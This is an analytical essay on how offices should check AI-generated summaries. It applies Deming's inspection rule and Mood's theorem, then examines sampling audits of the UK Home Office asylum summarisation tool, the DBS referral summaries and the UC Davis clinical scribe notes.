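The average also misleads if checkers find some errors more easily than others. Suppose they find 60% of the ordinary failures but only 10% of the grave ones, which might be omissions that leave the summary plausible. A full check then prevents about £40 of harm per failing summary, not £90, and pays only if more than half of all summaries fail. A four-minute search of the source for threats and deadlines costs £2. If it found 80% of the grave failures, it would prevent £80 of harm per failing summary and pay at any failure rate above 2.5%. The office should do this calculation separately for each kind of serious error.

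Some harms can't sensibly be priced, especially when they are irreversible and fall on someone who had no say in the decision to save money by checking less. Even for ordinary products, the American statistician W. Edwards Deming thought the loss of business from dissatisfied customers could be enormous and was impossible to estimate. Manufacturers therefore exclude some defects from the cost calculation. *Inspection Procedures*, from the telephone equipment maker Western Electric, calls for inspecting every unit if a defect could injure someone. This is another reason to check every housing file for threats of violence, regardless of the result of the cost calculation for lesser errors.

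### Deming's rule: check everything or nothing

In *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, Deming considers a factory that builds a product from purchased parts. Inspecting a part costs *k*₁. If a defective part gets into the product, the product fails its final test, and taking it apart and repairing it costs *k*₂. The replacement part costs the same either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The factory should inspect no parts if the share of defective ones is below *k*₁/*k*₂, and every part if the share is above it. The office's threshold is the same if its checks catch every error.

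The rule has no place for a sample, because the cost changes in a straight line with the share inspected. If the factory inspects a fraction *f* of the parts, the average cost per part is

*fk*₁ + (1 − *f*)*pk*₂.

Total expected cost changes linearly with *f*, the fraction of summaries checked, so it is lowest at either *f* = 0 or *f* = 1. In the invented office, checking a summary costs £20, while leaving it unchecked costs £7.50 in expected harm at a 5% failure rate. Checking 300 summaries costs £6,000 and prevents at most £2,250 of harm. If correcting errors is the only benefit counted, checking the sample loses at least £3,750.

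Deming describes a manufacturer that checked too much and a bank that checked too little. The manufacturer, which made televisions, tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each, although only one or two in 10,000 were defective and replacing a defective one later cost about $30. The threshold was 1%, so the tests cost far more than they saved. At the bank, in New York, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting an error later cost $500, which put the threshold at one error in 2,000. At least one transaction in 1,000 was wrong, so the bank should have checked them all.

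Deming adds that people who check work like the bank's may find only half of the errors, or two thirds at best. If they find half, the threshold doubles to one in 1,000, and checking everything might only break even for the bank. For critical work, Deming preferred to have two people do the same calculation independently and let a machine compare the results.

A sampling plan that costs less than checking everything can still cost more than checking nothing, so comparing it only with a full check can miss the cheapest option. In an example from Brown and Rutemiller, 4% of items are defective, and a defective item costs $10 to replace if inspectors find it but $30 if the defect turns up later. The cost per item is $1.60 with full inspection, $1.36 with a standard military sampling plan, and $1.20 (4% of $30) with no inspection.

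### Mood's theorem

If a process is stable, an office can't do better than both extremes by checking a sample from each batch and then checking the rest only if the sample looks bad. The statistician Alexander Mood proved this in 1943. Stable means that every item has the same fixed probability *p* of being defective, independently of the others, so the number of defects in the sample carries no information about the number in the rest.

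The proof takes only a few lines. Let a batch of *N* items contain *X* defects, and let *q* = 1 − *p*. The probability of *X* defects is C(*N*, *X*)*p*ˣ*q*ᴺ⁻ˣ, where the exponent x stands for *X*. Now draw *n* items at random. Given *X*, the probability that the sample contains *s* defects and the remainder contains the other *r* is C(*n*, *s*)C(*N* − *n*, *r*)/C(*N*, *X*). Multiplying the two probabilities cancels C(*N*, *X*) and leaves

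[C(*n*, *s*)*p*ˢ*q*ⁿ⁻ˢ] × [C(*N* − *n*, *r*)*p*ʳ*q*ᴺ⁻ⁿ⁻ʳ].

The first bracket depends only on the sample and the second only on the remainder, so the two counts are independent. If each summary has a 5% chance of failing and the office checks 100 from a batch of 1,000, the other 900 will contain 45 failures on average, whether the sample contained none or ten. Deming concludes that using the samples to choose which remainders to inspect is no better than tossing a coin.

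The result changes if batches differ by more or less than chance would produce. If every batch contained exactly 50 failures, finding more in the sample would mean fewer in the remainder, so the office should check the rest when the sample looks good. Sampling to decide which batches to check in full makes sense only if some batches are much worse than others, because a bad sample then points to a bad remainder.

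A sample does contain information about its batch, because the batch includes the sample. Barnett (1991) makes this point in *The Validity of Sampling Theory ...... A Response*, a reply to a magazine article that had wrongly concluded the opposite from the theorem. If the office finds ten failures among the 100 summaries it checks, its best estimate for the whole batch is 55, which is those ten plus the 45 expected among the other 900. If it finds none, the estimate is 45. But checking a tenth of the batch removes only a tenth of the variance in that estimate, since the other 900 summaries are as uncertain as before.

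### What a sample is good for

Both the rule and the theorem assume that *p* is fixed, and an office can apply the rule only if it knows which side of the threshold *p* is on. An office that has just installed a summarising tool knows neither *p* nor which side it is on. Its first 100 checks help it estimate *p*, which gives it information about all the later summaries. In *Probability as a Basis for Action* (1975), Deming distinguishes estimating what is in a fixed batch from finding a basis for action on the process that produced it.

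The value of that information depends on what the invented office would do with it. Suppose the office installs a new version and thinks there is a 90% chance that 3% of its summaries will fail and a 10% chance that 25% will. The expected failure rate is 5.2%, low enough to use the tool without checks. Over 10,000 summaries, the office would gain £55,000 if the rate is 3% and lose £275,000 if it is 25%, for an expected gain of £22,000.

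Now suppose the office first checks 100 summaries, at a cost of £2,000, and returns to handwritten summaries if the checkers report more than six failures. Even if the checkers find only 60% of failures, they would report, on average, about two at the lower failure rate and 15 at the higher one, so the chance of dropping a good version or keeping a bad one is below 1% in each case. The office's expected gain would rise to about £47,000 after paying for the checks. Almost all the benefit comes from avoiding a bad year, since the checks themselves correct only a handful of summaries.

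The same 100 checks would be worth much less to an office that already knew its rate was between 2% and 4%, because no likely result would change its decision. They would be worth nothing to an office that would keep the tool whatever the result. Managers should therefore decide before the audit which results would make them continue, repair the prompt or stop.

Failure rates also change. Papadakis, who supervised inspection technology at a manufacturer, notes that Deming's rule assumes continuous monitoring with control charts, which plot the failures in successive samples against the range that chance alone would produce. He adds that it assumes no batch made while the process was out of control reaches the inspectors. In several factories he describes, the process never became good enough to stop full inspection. Even when the rule calls for no inspection, Deming insists that a factory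 should look at some of its incoming material so that it is never without information.

Offices need that sample more than Deming's factories did. Deming assumes that a defective part always makes the product fail its final test, so a factory that skips inspection soon learns how many bad parts it let in. A summary has no final test, so if it leaves out the visits from Ms Rowe's former partner, the officer still makes a decision and closes the file, and the office may never discover the mistake.

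The failure rate can also differ between groups, and Deming recommends judging each supplier's parts by their own defect rate when the suppliers' parts can be kept separate. In the earlier housing example, 40% of the 200 summaries of interpreted calls failed, but only 1.8% of all summaries did. Checking all 200 would cost £4,000 and, if checkers detect 60% of failures, prevent £7,200 of harm, even though the overall failure rate is far below any threshold here. Writing those 200 by hand would be better still, because each AI summary saves £10 but costs £20 to check and leaves £24 of expected harm from failures that checkers miss.

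### Full checks after a failed sample

Dodge and Romig designed their tables for rectifying inspection, in which a failed sample leads to a full check of the batch. This is a sensible compromise if most batches are good and a few are terrible. Hald (1978) explains in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes* that the restrictions in the classical sampling plans are meant to protect against such outliers.

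Suppose the hypothetical office divides its year's work into ten batches of 1,000 summaries. It checks 30 from each batch and, if three or more fail, checks the other 970. The table shows the cost of checking plus the cost of the remaining harm, assuming checkers catch every failing summary they read.

| Failure rates in the ten batches | Check nothing | Check 30, then the rest if three or more fail | Check everything |
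|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 1%, one at 25% | £51,000 | £39,000 | £200,000 |
| All ten at 3.4% | £51,000 | £67,000 | £200,000 |

The average failure rate is 3.4% in both rows. In the first, the samples almost always identify the bad batch, and the method saves £12,000 compared with checking nothing. In the second, every batch has the same failure rate, so luck determines which ones are checked, as Mood's theorem predicts, and the method wastes £16,000. An office therefore needs to know how much its failure rate varies between batches before it adopts this method. A year of small samples, plotted month by month, would give it a fair idea.

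For suppliers whose quality swings unpredictably, Deming recommends simple rules from a 1982 dissertation by Joyce Orsini. Under these rules, a buyer inspects everything if a missed defect costs at least 1,000 times as much as an inspection, and nothing if it costs less than ten times as much. In between, the buyer inspects 200 items and checks the rest if even one is defective. This middle rule is strict. If 1% of items are defective, 87% of batches would get a full inspection, which makes little sense if a missed defect costs only 20 or 30 times as much as an inspection.

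A failed sample can also disrupt the office's work. Checking another 970 summaries takes about 650 hours, and the office can't predict which month it will need those hours. Deming warns that a production manager short of parts may take them uninspected, and a manager with a backlog of cases would face the same temptation. The method also works only if nobody uses the summaries before the sample is complete. If officials have already acted on them, a full check has to include reopening decisions, and each one costs far more than £20 to reopen.

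The office can often replace a whole batch of summaries for very little money, unlike a batch of machine parts. If the failures share a cause, such as a faulty prompt or a recording format that the tool misreads, the office can fix it, rerun the tool on the 1,000 source documents, and check a fresh sample of 30. That takes 20 hours instead of 650. The new sample has to be random and cover different documents from the first, because whoever repaired the prompt will have made sure that the known failures come out right.

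## How organisations have sampled AI summaries in practice

The housing office in the earlier examples knew how its checkers chose summaries and what counted as a failure. With a real tool, outsiders often don't know either of these things. The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has released enough figures about one tool to show why both matter. It checked every summary during a pilot in 2024, but only a sample after it gave the tool to all its asylum caseworkers in April 2026.

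The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses asylum interview transcripts, which can be 50 pages or longer, for the caseworkers who decide the claims. It runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. Much of what the public knows about the rollout comes from a six-month investigation by the group, a British digital rights organisation that wants the Home Office to suspend the tool.

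### A pilot that checked every summary

The Home Office ran the pilot in two phases of eight weeks, in two offices it chose because they were available. In each phase, 15 caseworkers worked without the tool, while 60 used it in the first phase and 45 in the second. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a 32% reduction in review time.

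The Home Office gives no margin of error for its 23-minute figure, which is uncertain because caseworkers logged their own cases and the comparison depends on very few people. If the same 15 people worked without the tool in both phases, they logged about six cases each. Some people read much faster than others, so cases from the same person are not independent. If the correlation between them were 0.3, the 95 cases would give only as much information as about 37 independent ones.

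Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed the 9% they judged to be inaccurate or missing information, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. Reviewers later looked at a selection of decisions and found about the same quality with and without the tool, and none of the faults they recorded had to do with the summaries. But the pilot tested the tool together with a full check, which had already removed the summaries most likely to mislead caseworkers or waste their time.

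The summaries also gave no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Anyone who doubted a statement had to search up to 50 pages for it, and some caseworkers said the summaries saved them little time as a result.

In the first phase of the survey, 26 of 60 caseworkers replied. The Home Office discarded the results of the second phase because only six of 45 replied. Of the 26, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using the tool, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. Six people (23%, with a 95% interval of 9% to 44%) were not fully confident in what the summaries contained. This figure measures trust rather than errors, and it covers only summaries that specialists had already passed.

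Even so, the minister then responsible for asylum gave Parliament both figures, 9% and 23%, as error rates in a written answer on 20 April 2026, a week before the tool went live (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*).

### The 203 summaries checked after the rollout

Between April and July 2026, the Home Office's own subject specialists checked 203 summaries. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 139 passed and 45 failed. Summaries that fail or are flagged go to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed again.

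The passes and failures add up to 184, so the published accounts leave 19 summaries unexplained. Some of these may have been flagged without failing. If all 45 failures were among the 56 summaries sent to a second review, the other 11 must have been flagged for some other reason. They could be part of the 19, but that would still leave eight unexplained. The failure rate depends on what happened to the unexplained summaries.

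| Way of counting | Summaries | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| First-review failures among all those checked | 45 of 203 | 22% |
| First-review failures among those with a known result | 45 of 184 | 24% |
| The same, if all 19 unexplained summaries failed | 64 of 203 | 32% |
| Second-review failures among all those checked | 30 of 203 | 15% |

The second review also shows how much the specialists disagreed. If all 45 failures were reviewed again and only 30 of the 56 summaries failed, the second reviewers must have cleared at least 15 of the 45. Either the first reviewers flagged many failures wrongly or the two groups applied the standard differently.

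The 15% doesn't fully account for failures the first reviewers missed, because most of the 139 summaries that passed never had a second review. If the first reviewers caught only two thirds of the failing summaries, the 30 confirmed failures would imply 45 in total, which would bring the rate back to 22%.

### What the sample can support

If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the 95% confidence interval for the 22% is about 17% to 28%. Even for the lower figure of 15%, it is about 10% to 20%. Anyone who had decided beforehand to tolerate a failure rate of 5% could conclude that the tool's rate was well above that.

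Critics have focused on the small share of summaries the Home Office checked, which Open Rights Group puts at 0.3%. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* explains that this figure compares the 203 checks with an estimated 70,000 cases. The estimate multiplies an average of 17,515 cases a month by four months. It is probably too high, because the tool became operational only on 27 April. Three months would give about 52,500 cases and a share of 0.4%. The Home Office has not disclosed the number of summaries, which may differ from the number of cases.

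The share of summaries checked hardly affects the margin of error. A random sample of 203 has a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points if the tool produced 70,000 summaries, and 5.6 points if it produced 7,000.

How the specialists chose the summaries matters far more, and the Home Office has not explained it. Open Rights Group calls the exercise "dip sampling", a British term for checking a selection of cases that need not be random. If the specialists picked long or complicated interviews, or summaries that someone had complained about, 22% is probably too high for the tool as a whole. If they took cases from the offices that had used the tool longest, 22% could be too low.

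The results also do not distinguish interviews by language, length or nationality, or separate summaries that were wrong from those that were merely unhelpful. The pilot was too small to test whether outcomes differed between most groups, and the Home Office recommended continuous monitoring in the early stages of any rollout to make sure that they did not. A sample of 203 is also too small to detect many such differences. If 20 of the summaries came from interviews in one language and four of them failed, the 95% interval for that language's failure rate would run from 6% to 44%. A breakdown could still reveal a group with a very high failure rate, like the interpreted calls in the housing example.

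The version of the tool is unknown too. Illingworth quotes the Home Office as saying its AI tools are "still in early deployment and iteration", so the 203 summaries may come from several versions of the prompt. If a change in June halved the failure rate, an average from April to July would not show it.

Outsiders have had little success in finding out more. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner, who rules on disputes over access to official records, upheld the Home Office's refusal to release information about how it had evaluated its pilots. The ICO's decision, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), was made on the grounds that some of the material concerned policy-making and some had come to the department in confidence. The borders inspector may be able to see more. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog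 Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the inspector has asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing next year's topics, but will not confirm whether the tool is one of them. The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations.

### Why 9% and 22% may not be comparable

Open Rights Group concludes that the failure rate after the rollout, whether 22% or 15%, is significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. If the specialists in the pilot checked about as many summaries as the 334 cases that caseworkers logged, the 95% interval for the difference between 22% and 9% is about 7 to 20 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The interval for the difference between 15% and 9% is roughly zero to 12 points, and chance could just about account for that gap.

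The pilot and the rollout used different standards, so even a real difference between the two results would not mean that the tool got worse. In the pilot, technical specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information. After the rollout, subject specialists failed a summary if they judged it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gave it a score of 2 or lower for factual consistency. An accurate but badly organised summary could pass the old standard and fail the new one, and a summary that left out an important fact could do the opposite.

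The cases also changed, because the pilot covered two offices that happened to be available, while the rollout reached every asylum caseworker in the country, including any who handle kinds of claim those offices seldom see. Some of the increase may also come from the checkers, since specialists who have to read hundreds of summaries before an eight-week pilot can proceed might be more willing to pass a doubtful one than specialists with a marking form and no deadline.

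The Home Office could tell these explanations apart with fairly little work if it has kept the pilot's summaries, including the ones it removed. Its current checkers could mark a random 100 of them using the current form, mixed with recent summaries so that the checkers could not tell which were old. If about 22% of the old summaries failed, the new standard would explain the increase. If about 9% failed, the tool or the cases must have changed.

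### Omissions and the error inbox

One of the five criteria on the marking form, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. Illingworth reports that a low relevance score can't make a summary fail.

Suppose a woman tells her interviewer that the police detained her twice, and that she fled because of what happened the second time. A summary that describes only the first detention could be accurate in every sentence. If a checker also found it useful for getting to know the case, they would have to pass it, even if they gave it a poor score for relevance. Another checker might decide it was not useful and fail it, since the form leaves that to individual judgement. Many summaries with serious omissions may therefore not be counted in the 22%.

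The rule makes some sense if the caseworker uses the summary only as a guide and reads the whole transcript, because she will come across the second detention there. It makes much less sense if she skims the transcript because she has read the summary. Either way, the Home Office already has the relevance scores for the 203 summaries and could publish them without any more checking.

Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to freedom of information response FOI2026 10371, cited by Illingworth. If 15% of about 52,500 summaries failed, there were about 7,800 failures, or one report for every 1,100 failures. Illingworth is right that the number of reports reflects how people use the inbox more than how good the summaries are, because people who spot an error usually deal with it without recording it.

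### What the checking cost

The pilot figures give a rough estimate of the checking time. If 23 minutes is 32% of the usual time, a caseworker without the tool takes about 72 minutes to review a transcript. At that pace, reading the transcripts for 203 summaries would take about 244 hours. If the second reviewers read all 56 of their transcripts in full, that would add 67 hours.

The next table compares these hours with the time the tool would save at 23 minutes per summary. The last row assumes the tool produced far fewer summaries than the number of cases suggests.

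| Summaries produced | Hours saved | Cost of 203 checks | Cost including second reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 26,800 | 0.9% of the saving | 1.2% |
| 52,500 | 20,100 | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 20,000 | 7,700 | 3.2% | 4.1% |

Checking takes little time in every row. Even if a proper comparison took twice as long as an ordinary reading, the 203 checks would take less than 2% of the time saved by 70,000 summaries. The Home Office could therefore run a much better audit. Checking 200 random summaries in each of five groups, such as the most common interview languages, would take about 1,200 hours, or 4.5% of the time saved. If 22% of the summaries in a group failed, the audit would measure that rate to within about 6 percentage points.

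Checking every summary would take 72 minutes per summary, when each one saves only 23 minutes, so caseworkers would do better to read the transcripts without any summaries. That may be why the specialists' full check did not continue after the pilot.

By the same arithmetic, the tool needs a fairly low failure rate to be worthwhile. If 22% of unchecked summaries fail, saving 23 minutes per summary is worthwhile only if the average failing summary does less harm than losing about an hour and three quarters of staff time. Most failures may well do less harm than that, particularly those that are just unhelpful. But if one failing summary in 50 led to a wrong decision and the rest did no harm, the tool would be worthwhile only if a wrong decision were no worse than losing 87 hours of staff time. An appeal alone might take up much of that time, and a wrong decision could also send someone back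 to a country where they are in danger.

The saving may also be smaller than the pilot suggests. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, Open Rights Group found that monthly initial asylum decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time between interview and decision was 29% longer. These figures show no sign of the 23-minute saving, but they don't show that the tool slowed anyone down either, because staffing, policy and the mix of claims can all change them.

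### Whether caseworkers still read the transcript

Ministers maintain that a faulty summary cannot decide a claim. Norris (2026) told Parliament on 28 April, in another answer titled *Asylum*, that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before they decide. Bot Mutiny reports that a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED the AI tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information. None of the caseworkers interviewed in the pilot thought the summaries had influenced their decisions.

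Illingworth replies that the 23 minutes saved would otherwise be spent reading the transcript. On this view, the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript, so ministers cannot promise the full saving and also promise that the transcript will be read in full.

That goes a little too far, because people can read faster when they already know what a document is about. Caseworkers told the Home Office that the summary refreshed their memory and helped them see what the claim was based on. Without it, a caseworker who comes back to a case weeks after the interview might have to read parts of the transcript twice. But cutting the time by a third is a lot for a document that can run to 50 pages or more, and the Home Office did not measure which pages caseworkers read. The caseworkers' statements about their own independence are weak evidence, since people are poor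 judges of how much a summary has swayed them.

Even caseworkers who read every page might still miss the errors. The rule requires them to read the evidence, which is a different task from comparing it with the summary, and reviewers in the studies described earlier often missed errors even with the source in front of them.

The department's routine quality checks examine interviews and decisions, but Illingworth reports that they do not cover the summaries. Norris said the checks assess whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted in support of a claim. But a caseworker who relied on a summary that left out the second detention could write a decision that mentions every document and still overlooks that detention.

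The Home Office could test its position by picking 100 recent cases at random in which the specialists had found an important omission, and checking how often the written decision dealt with the missing fact. If it nearly always did, caseworkers are reading the transcripts and omissions matter less than critics fear. If it often did not, the rule that caseworkers read all the evidence is not protecting claimants. To find 100 such cases, the specialists would need to check many more than 203 summaries for omissions, but they could do this as part of the larger audit.

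Claimants could help find omissions at little cost to the department, because they know what they said. They may correct the record of the interview but never see the summary, and the Home Office does not specifically tell them that it has used AI. Asking a random group of claimants or their lawyers what a summary leaves out would find omissions that no specialist would think to look for. Claimants have an interest in the result, so a specialist would still have to check each objection against the transcript, but she would know what to look for.

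### Referrals about people who work with children

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps the UK's lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. Employers and others refer people to it, and a team of about 16 caseworkers takes a first look at around 1,200 referrals a month. Each referral that arrives through the online portal now comes with an AI summary of the evidence. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) describes the tool, drawing on the official record that the DBS published in October 2026.

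The DBS tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and finally on about 140 real cases. It has not published how accurate the summaries were. Suppose it chose the 140 cases at random. If no summaries failed, it could put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 2%. If 22% failed, as in the Home Office's sample, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way.

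The DBS tool's summaries are, in one respect, easier to check than the Home Office pilot's were. Each point cites the document it came from, so a caseworker can go straight to the evidence. The DBS lists sampling for quality assurance among its safeguards, along with training and a requirement to review the source material. However, the details quoted from the record do not include how many summaries it samples or how it picks them.

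Software also checks the summaries, testing whether each answer follows from the evidence the tool retrieved and adds nothing to it. Illingworth points out that a summary could pass these tests even if the tool had missed a whole page of the referral, because the tests compare the summary only with the passages the tool found. Every citation would still lead to the right place.

An audit should therefore concentrate on the referrals that caseworkers close at this stage. If a summary makes someone look more dangerous than the evidence supports, the mistake can still be corrected later, because the DBS must send anyone it intends to bar the information it is relying on and allow eight weeks for a reply. If a summary leaves out the worst allegation and the caseworker closes the case, the DBS sends no such letter. If 1% of closed referrals contain such a mistake, auditors would again need to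 read 299 of them in full to have a 95% chance of finding one. At 1,200 referrals a month, that is a reasonable amount of work to spread over half a year. Someone other than the 16 people who closed the cases should do it.

### The clinic notes that physicians chose to rate

The pilot at UC Davis Health checked a much larger share of its documents than the Home Office did. Physicians rated 356 (4.7%) of the 7,545 notes that the AI scribe drafted over two months in 2024. Of the rated notes, 5.3% had a serious error. If these notes were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would be about 3% to 8%.

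However, Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that all 31 physicians were volunteers and early adopters of the technology, so the sample was not random. The project team asked each physician to rate ten notes on each of two days, for a total of up to 620 ratings. Despite regular reminders, the typical physician rated 11 of the 20 notes, so more than 40% of the ratings were missing.

The missing ratings could bias the serious-error rate in either direction, and a confidence interval calculated from the 356 ratings doesn't account for that. Busy physicians may skip the form after a long, complicated visit, when the scribe is most likely to make a serious mistake, which would make the rate look too low. Or they may fill it in only when something annoys them, which would inflate it. If 15% of the 264 unrated notes had contained a serious error, the rate across all 620 would have been over 9% instead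 of 5.3%.

The number of notes each physician produced with the scribe during the pilot also varied widely, from 10 to 809. If the heaviest user rated 11 notes, each rated note represented about 74, whereas a physician who produced 10 notes could have rated them all. Counting all ratings equally therefore gives light users too much influence over the estimate for the 7,545 notes. Weighting each physician's results by the number of notes they produced would correct this, but it would not correct for physicians choosing which visits to rate.

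A hospital that repeats the exercise could have the scribe's software choose visits at random and ask the physician for a rating before signing the note. Because physicians rate from memory, the hospital would also need a reviewer to compare some of the chosen notes with recordings of the visits, including all the notes that physicians did not rate.
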